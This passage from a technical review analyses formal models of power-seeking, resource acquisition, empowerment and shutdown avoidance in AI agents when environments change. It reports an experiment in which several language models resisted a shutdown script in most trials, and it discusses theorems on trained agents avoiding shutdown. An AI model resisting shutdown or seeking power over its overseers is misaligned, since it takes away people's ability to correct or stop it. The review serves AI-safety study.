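The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be worth more to the agent, whatever its goal. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. If an agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, and utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, then its expected utility is at least 1 − δ. It could prefer only an alternative worth more than that.

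The lotteries concern final outcomes, so control must last until the outcome is settled. An agent might control everything today but have a 1% chance at each step of losing that control for good. If the outcome depends on the situation at step 100, the agent still has control then with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so its power is far from absolute. An agent that can bring about its preferred outcome early, in a form that later changes can't undo, avoids most of this loss of power.

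Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be less informative in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power. Power in this sense also doesn't always come at others' expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for different toppings, they all have absolute power over the order.

### Regions and resources

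Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask whether an agent would leave alone a part of the universe that it doesn't care about. Their model does contain transition functions, but it divides the universe into regions with separate ones. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. If region i has state s_i and receives resources R_i and action a_i, then

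next state of region i = T_i(a_i, s_i),
resources returned from region i = T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i).

The allocated resources, which can represent energy, matter or technology, also determine which actions are possible in the region. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region and depends only on the final states. The agent follows the feasible plan with the highest utility.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources put into it and some action produces new ones. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no initial resources. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning its utility doesn't depend on that region's state. If a free lunch exists there, some optimal plan takes resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, *every* optimal plan does so. The last theorem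 extends this to an agent that cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

These results hold for each utility function that meets the conditions. They don't rely on counting goals, so the objection about permuted goals doesn't apply to them. Whether real agents would be indifferent to the regions where people live is a separate question.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares keep T_i, T_i^R and the set of possible actions fixed, but all three could vary over time. The proof of their main lemma takes a plan that gains nothing from region i and inserts a cheap lunch there. It shows, one time step at a time, that the agent always has at least as many resources as under the original plan and can still take the same actions in the other regions. The argument for each time step uses only the rules in force at that step. The theorems therefore still hold if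 the agent knows in advance how the rules will change and the inserted plan is a cheap lunch under the rules in force when the agent carries it out.

The lemma requires the regions to stay independent. If stripping region 1 leads an operator to change the rules in region 2, the agent can no longer act there as before, and the lemma fails. The model also assumes deterministic rules, so it would have to be extended to cover random changes.

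The paper informally describes solar panels as a "cheap lunch" because they take energy to build and return it later. The formal definition is stricter, since it requires every single action to return what the agent put in. A change of rules therefore can't leave an agent that follows the formal definition with an unrecovered investment, whereas an agent that builds solar panels loses energy if the sky darkens before they have returned what it took to build them.

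The paper's example, the Bit Universe, depends more heavily on fixed rules. Each region contains m bits. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which destroys it and releases a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 outside region h, and is indifferent to the bits in h. If the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in region h.

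Part of the argument is that if two unburned bits remained, the agent could add a few steps at the end of the plan, burn one bit and use the energy to improve another region. This assumes that burning a bit still releases energy by then. Suppose bits in region h release energy only during the first three steps. With m = 100 bits in the region, the agent still strips it while that is useful, but it can gain energy from at most three bits and has no reason to touch the other 97.

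### Random desires and later choices

*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) also starts from decisions instead of transitions. Its hypothetical superintelligent agent, Sia, assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric about a common mean, so for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Sia can still be more likely to make some first moves than others, because one move may be the start of many plans.

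In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Only one plan takes the first prize, and the rest begin by waiting. With five prizes and no option to refuse the last, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This assumes that the draws come from the same distribution and that each plan leads to a known prize.

The bias towards more choices does not guarantee that Sia keeps its options open, or even stays alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, it will probably pull the trigger.

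A second bias can work against the first. When the draws are normal, Sia is more likely to choose a plan that leaves less to chance, because a plan's expected utility varies more across sets of desires when the plan leads to a single world than when its probability is spread over many. The standard deviation of the expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. In a forum discussion, Gallow considered a decision in which the two biases favor different choices and had no idea which bias would be stronger.

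How likely an agent is to keep its options open can depend on whether it sees a change before acting. Suppose Sia can take one of two prizes today or wait and choose from ten options tomorrow. If every option leads to a known world, Sia waits with probability 10/12, or 0.83. Now suppose a random change tomorrow determines which of 100 equally likely worlds each option leads to, with no overlap between options. If Sia must choose without seeing the change, the standard deviation of each later option's expected value falls to a tenth of what it was, and the probability of waiting falls to about 0.32. If Sia sees the change first and can pick the best of the ten worlds then available, the probability rises to about 0.88.

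These figures assume independent desires, which is doubtful. An agent would probably value very similar worlds in much the same way. If the 100 worlds differed only in small details, spreading an option over them would hardly reduce its standard deviation, and the hidden change would have much less effect.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's influence without mentioning goals at all. As Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, recount, Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry to a later observation:

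empowerment = max I(A₁, …, A_n ; O_n), over all distributions of action sequences.

Here A₁, …, A_n are the actions and O_n is the observation that follows them. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the agent's actions determine the observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce.

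An agent in the yard at time 1, before the gates open at time 3, cannot influence its location at time 2, so its one-step empowerment is 0 bits. By time 5 it could be in the yard, the shed or the tower, so its four-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks, much as POWER depends on the discount rate.

The original definition covers only action sequences fixed in advance. Capdepuy's 2011 version allows the agent to react to what it observes. Abel and colleagues extend this to any two stretches of an interaction. In their framework, an agent maps the history so far to probabilities of actions, and an environment maps it to probabilities of observations. The only restriction is that the sets of actions and observations are finite, with at least two members each. The framework doesn't require states, and the environment can change on any schedule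 because its probabilities can depend on the length of the history. An environment that changes at random, or in a way the agent can't see, also fits, because each history still determines the probability of the next observation.

For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, they define the *generalised directed information* as

I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) = Σ I(A_{a:min(b,i)} ; O_i | A_{1:a−1}, O_{1:i−1}),

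summed over i from max(a, c) to d. Each term measures how much the actions in the window reveal about one observation, beyond what the actions before the window and all earlier observations already reveal. Conditioning on that history keeps the measure from crediting the window with the effects of earlier actions. Empowerment is the largest value of this quantity that any agent in a given set can achieve.

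### What the agent gives up in plasticity

Swapping actions and observations in the same formula gives a measure of how much an agent's observations affect its actions, which Abel and colleagues call *plasticity*. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity. In a poker game between two agents, each player's actions are the other's observations, so one player's plasticity equals the other's empowerment.

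For a given agent and environment, the two quantities obey a conservation law:

I(A_{a:b} ; O_{c:d} | earlier history) = I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) + I(O_{c:d} → A_{a:b}),

where the last term counts only the influence of observations on later actions. All the information that the actions and observations share has flowed in one direction or the other. The proof repeatedly applies the chain rule for mutual information and places no condition on the environment, so it holds however the rules change.

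Theorem 4.8 follows from this law, since two sequences can't share more information than either can carry. If both windows last n steps, empowerment and plasticity add up to at most n times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions or observations, whichever is smaller. With two actions and two observations, their sum over ten steps is at most ten bits. The published formula uses b − a for the length of a window that includes both endpoints, so it counts one step too few. A single binary action copied into a single observation carries one bit, but the formula gives a limit of zero. The trade-off applies only within the same pair of windows, so an agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

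Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms numbered 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss does. The table gives one-step empowerment for n = 4, assuming that the coin is fair and that the lever, when it works, lets the mouse choose whether the light is on or off.

| Room | Chance that the lever works | Chance that the coin decides | Empowerment (bits) |
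|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the non-stationary variant, the coin's bias gradually changes. A mouse that stays in room 4 has complete control of the light but learns nothing about the change. In room 0 it has no control, but every flash is evidence about the coin. The room with the most empowerment is therefore the worst room for learning how the environment is changing, which could matter if the mouse later has to leave it.

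Plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, including one that changes on a fixed schedule, because the actions so far already determine each observation. The yard is deterministic, so, oddly, an agent that doesn't know when the gates will open has zero plasticity there even if it reacts when they do. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on the agent's memory or beliefs instead. One could also replace the schedule with a probability distribution that represents the agent's uncertainty, which would make the environment random from the agent's point of view.

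### Agents that pursue information

Measuring plasticity and empowerment doesn't require a fixed transition function, but the methods for maximising them often do. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, return to a Markov decision process with fixed transition probabilities p. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation in terms of the next step and the value of what follows. Theirs is

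V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a' | s, a, s') / q(a' | s, a) ) + γV(s', a') ],

where s and a are the last state and action, and s' and a' are the next ones. The maximum is over policies π, and q is the probability of a' averaged over the possible next states. The logarithm rewards the agent for making its next action depend on where it has just arrived.

Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a unique solution, because each update shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. The proof doesn't compare the rules at different times, so it still holds if V and p are given a time index, although without a deadline V then has infinitely many values to compute. They also acknowledge a mismatch between their equation and the directed-information definition. Early in one experiment, policies with the same value had different amounts of plasticity.

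In another experiment, an agent chooses between two rooms in a 35-state gridworld. In one room it can move freely, and in the other every action sends it to a random state in the same room. The agent that maximises plasticity goes to the random room. With independent uniform rewards, an agent there has a POWER of only 1/2, since its actions don't affect where it goes next.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim about behaviour. They study Self-AIXI, a learning version of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and maximises expected reward. These environments include many whose rules vary, since a computer program can include a schedule of changes. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions with a mixture of policies ζ, which gradually approaches the optimal policy π*.

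Variational empowerment is an approximation to empowerment that is easier to compute. Hayashi and Takahashi write it as

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ),

where the KL divergence measures how far ζ is from π* at each step. As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence goes to zero. They conclude that the agent maximises variational empowerment and that power-seeking can arise from this drive as well as from the pursuit of reward.

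The equation supports only the weaker conclusion that learning removes the gap between empowerment and its approximation, not that learning raises empowerment. Suppose the reward is highest in a permanent "off" state. The optimal policy switches the agent off, and a successful learner comes to predict this perfectly. The divergence is then zero, and so is the agent's empowerment, because its actions no longer have any effect. An agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment would seek control for its own sake, as Hayashi and Takahashi say, but an agent that only learns to predict its optimal policy has no such bonus.

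### High scores and actual choices

The accounts differ in what they imply about an agent's choices once the rules can change.

| Account | Changes it allows | What it proves about choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | Any that fit in a finite tree | Random goals favour the larger set of lotteries when the two sets can be ranked |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Known dates, independent regions (extension worked out here) | An optimal agent takes useful resources from regions it is indifferent to |
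| Gallow | Any with probabilities the agent can assign | Random desires favour moves that begin more plans, other things equal |
| Abel and colleagues | Any | Nothing, since they measure influence without giving the agent a goal |
| Lucas and Precup | None as published | What an agent does if plasticity is its goal |
| Hayashi and Takahashi | Any computable schedule | Convergence to optimal reward, without a preference for high empowerment |

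Even a correct measure of how useful power would be does not determine whether an agent will pursue it. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many goals, though most people don't try because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Empowerment is an even weaker guide to what an agent will choose, because it doesn't measure usefulness for any goal.

Tarsney's elimination and boosting trees show that empowerment and an agent's preferences can rank options differently. If the agent observes the final outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 3 − 1, or 0.58 bits, in the elimination tree and 0.21 bits in the boosting tree. Other measures give the same ranking. With independent uniform utilities, the average best value is 0.625 for elimination and 0.6 for boosting. Tarsney's average, over all events, of the highest probability the agent can give to an event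 is 0.69 for elimination and 0.65 for boosting. Yet an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 prefers boosting whichever outcome is worth 1, so every variant in that orbit favours the tree with less empowerment.

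## Trained agents that meet a changed environment

Most of the agents considered so far start with a goal and plan perfectly. A trained agent gets both its goal and its skills from experience in one environment, and people may then use it in another. The simplest case is a single change between training and use. (Calculations without a named source are again worked out here.)

### Goals that fit the training data

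In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's action the best one in each state it visited. The agent may learn any of these functions, including ones its designers did not intend.

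One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the data equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the agent arrives in a state it has never seen. One action shuts it down for certain, and the others lead to other unseen states. Krakovna and Kramar count the shutdown state's reward only once, when the agent enters it. For another unseen state x, let V be the expected discounted number of visits under some policy, where a visit at the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. Suppose V is above 1. If shutdown is optimal, then

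r(off) ≥ V · r(x), and so r(off) > r(x).

Swap the two rewards. Visiting x is now worth at least V · r(off), while shutdown is worth only r(x), so shutdown is no longer optimal. The agent never received either reward in training, so the swap leaves its training rewards unchanged. (The strict inequality also needs r(off) to be above 0. If every reachable reward is 0, all choices tie and the swap does nothing.)

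Theorem 2 applies this to n such states. Each swap gives a different reward function, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, by the general retargetability theorem. Krakovna and Kramar require x to be recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to return to it, so V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For a room that the agent enters at the tenth step and never leaves, V exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82.

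Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, which they represent as a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, with equal probability.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any training state.

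The setting also assumes that the shutdown state is new and that the agent finds the best plan for its goal in the new situation, which requires it to know the rules there. If trainers had already taught the agent when to shut down, swapping the shutdown state's reward could contradict the training data.

The proof also seems to need a condition that the paper does not list. If a training state has an untried exit to an unseen room, a large reward in that room could make the exit better than the action the agent learned. The swapped reward function would then no longer be compatible. The agent must therefore be unable to move between training states and new states in either direction, as when CoinRun levels are separate.

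### Familiar rooms under new rules

The theorem keeps the transition function fixed while the agent enters unfamiliar states. Changing the transition function in familiar states can have a different effect. For example, suppose an agent learns in training to choose room A over room B. Builders then close A and install an off switch, so the agent has to choose between B and shutdown.

There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to "off", A and B, but only three fit the training data, because A must be worth more than B. After the change, B is the only room left, and it is worth 0 in two of those three assignments. Most of the goals that fit the training data therefore favour shutdown.

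The theorem applies again if a goal can assign B different values before and after the change. B under the new rules then counts as an unseen state, and at least as many compatible goals favour B as favour shutdown. As with time-stamped states, whether the theorem applies depends on whether goals may refer to the date.

The rules may also keep changing after the agent reaches the new situation. The proof requires V to be above 1, but the agent doesn't have to be able to return to x forever. A room that the agent can occupy for the first two steps has V = 1 + γ, which is enough even if the room then disappears, as long as the agent knows the schedule.

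This robustness comes from counting the shutdown reward once. On the moving floor described earlier, with rewards of 10, 8 and 0, shutdown was better in four of six variants because the agent collected the "off" reward at all ten steps. If it collects that reward only once, staying on is better in all six variants.

The theorem can be applied to each change separately if every change brings new states and the agent doesn't learn in between. With nine suitable rooms each time, at most a tenth of the compatible goals favour shutdown at any one change. But this could be a different tenth each time, so the theorem allows every compatible goal to have favoured shutdown at least once by the tenth change. If the agent does learn between changes, the set of compatible goals shrinks, and the states it has visited can no longer be used in the swap.

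### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every goal compatible with it. The earlier point about permuted values also applies here: extra bad options do little to make an agent choose one. Thorstad adds that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one.

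CoinRun supports part of this objection. Most reward functions that fit the training levels assign arbitrary values to states in new levels, and few of those functions would send an agent reliably to the end of the level. The agent went there because it had generalised from training, but it had used the wrong feature. An agent may therefore still not learn the intended lesson about shutdown, even if the equal-probability assumption is wrong.

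Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Trained systems can therefore resist shutdown in a new situation, but how often they resist depends heavily on the wording of the request. A count of compatible goals does not account for this effect of wording.

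### Learners that approach a limit

Some agents keep learning while they act, so their choice probabilities change over time. Let p_t(A | θ) be the probability that a learner picks from the set A after t steps of training with goal parameter θ. Suppose p_t approaches a limit p for each θ, and p satisfies the n-fold "most" inequality for B over A. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, p_t satisfies the same inequality from some finite time onwards.

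They give the example of value iteration, an algorithm that approaches an optimal policy by repeatedly updating its estimate of each state's value. If the conjecture is true, a long but finite run would show the tendency to seek power, whatever random estimates it started with.

The conjecture is easy to prove for a single orbit if the limit has no ties. In each of the orbit's finitely many variants, p_t eventually favours the same set as p, so the counts eventually agree. The conjecture can fail if there are ties. Suppose p gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each in every variant. The inequality holds in the limit because p does not favour A in any variant. But a learner that picks A with probability 1/2 + 1/t favours A in every variant, however long it trains.

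Even without ties, no single time may work for every orbit, because options with closer values take longer to rank. With γ = 0.9 and starting errors of at most 1, value iteration needs up to 29 rounds to rank two options whose values differ by 0.1, and up to 73 if they differ by 0.001.

If the rules never stop changing, the limit may not exist. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1 and the rules change every 20 rounds. Value iteration is then certain to rank two options correctly before the next change only if their values differ by more than about 0.24. If every set of rules favours B, the tendency can reappear between changes wherever the differences are large enough. If some sets of rules favour A, the learner may alternate between A and B forever.

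Turner and Tadepalli prove a finite-time result for one simple learner. It has 100 trials to find the best of five levers, and on each trial it explores with probability ε instead of pulling the lever that looks best. Across each orbit, it settles on one of the last four levers at least four times as often as on the first. The proof relies on the learner almost certainly having tried the best lever, which has a probability of at least 0.92 when ε = 0.1. If someone rewires the levers ten trials before the end, the lower bound on that probability for the remaining trials is only 0.22.

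### What a learner can discover

Exploration matters even more when the options are many steps away. Turner and Tadepalli consider *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward that depends on the items the agent holds at the end, and ask whether changing the item weights can get a learner to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave under any weights, so it is not retargetable away from that room, even though the game offers many more options outside.

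A learner that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the first room's key. If it stays for the key, swapping the two items' weights makes it leave for the sword. (If it can collect both and both weights are positive, it should leave either way.) Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, can probably discover many more combinations of items, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable. They speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable.

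Only the options a learner has found matter to its behavior. Suppose a door unlocks partway through training. An agent that knows when this will happen can plan to use the door immediately, but a learner has to try it first, and may have stopped trying after finding it locked many times.

### Agents that stop adapting

A learner can also lose the ability to adjust to new rules, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Plasticity here means a neural network's ability to keep learning, a looser notion than the information measure described earlier. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, using two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The reward function stayed the same while the transition function changed every 500,000 steps.

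In one set of experiments, the floor's friction rose or fell through 15 levels between 0.5 and 4.0. In the other, selected joints lost their strength in steps of 25% until they were paralysed, and then regained it. The team ran every algorithm 15 times in each experiment. They compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and PFO, a variant designed to preserve plasticity, with their own method, EPPO, which also estimates how uncertain its value predictions are. This uncertainty is meant to rise when the rules change, which should keep the network learning. Some versions of EPPO also add a bonus for exploring where uncertainty is high.

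In the example Akgül and colleagues highlight, PPO and PFO lost their ability to adapt after 1 million steps (two settings of the environment), while EPPO kept improving. The table shows the average return at the end of each setting, with one of the two bonus versions in the last column.

| Experiment | PPO | PFO | EPPO, no bonus | EPPO, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All friction experiments | 2,475 | 2,371 | 2,790 | 3,120 |
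| All joint experiments | 2,310 | 2,376 | 2,881 | 3,039 |
| HalfCheetah, rising friction | 2,720 | 1,906 | 2,978 | 3,872 |
| Ant, both back legs weakened | 2,188 | 2,454 | 2,533 | 2,400 |

The advantage is large for HalfCheetah but small or absent in some of the Ant experiments. The comparison also lacks an agent trained from scratch in each setting, so the averages alone can't separate lost plasticity from slow learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment that found a similar decline over a longer period. In it, an ant-like robot trained with standard PPO at first adjusted its gait when the friction changed, but became less able to do so as training went on.

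*Plasticine* (2025), which presents a set of benchmarks for plasticity loss, reports that the loss becomes more severe as the environment becomes less stationary. Random noise has a less consistent effect. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added controlled noise to the observations and actions of agents in three simulated control tasks. The noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates were unstable.

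None of these experiments offered the agents a choice about shutdown or about keeping options open, but the yard example suggests how a loss of plasticity could affect such a choice. Suppose a learner repeats the task many times, caring only about its final location, and builders permanently open the gates to the shed and the tower partway through training. A learner that has stopped adapting still compares only the cellar and the yard, so it goes right in 12 of the 24 cases, while one that adapts goes right in 18. If the builders instead close gates that used to be open, the learner that has stopped adapting still goes right in 18 cases. Losing plasticity can therefore prevent a new tendency from forming or preserve an old one after the environment no longer supports it.

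### Whether trained policies pursue reward

Both lines of argument describe trained agents in terms of reward functions. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* warns against taking this too literally. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument in a footnote, which says that reward changes the network during training and affects how it generalises, but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations outside its training.

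In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions are compatible if they concern different algorithms.

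Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent pursues some reward function, though not necessarily its training reward. Turner's argument gives no reason to expect a network trained with PPO to pursue any reward function. The general retargetability theorem requires only that permuting the rewards used in training redirects the policy's choices in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that this will be true of advanced agents in the real world. When the transition function changes, someone would have to check this condition again, because a training process that responds to such permutations on a rough floor may not respond the same way on a slippery one.
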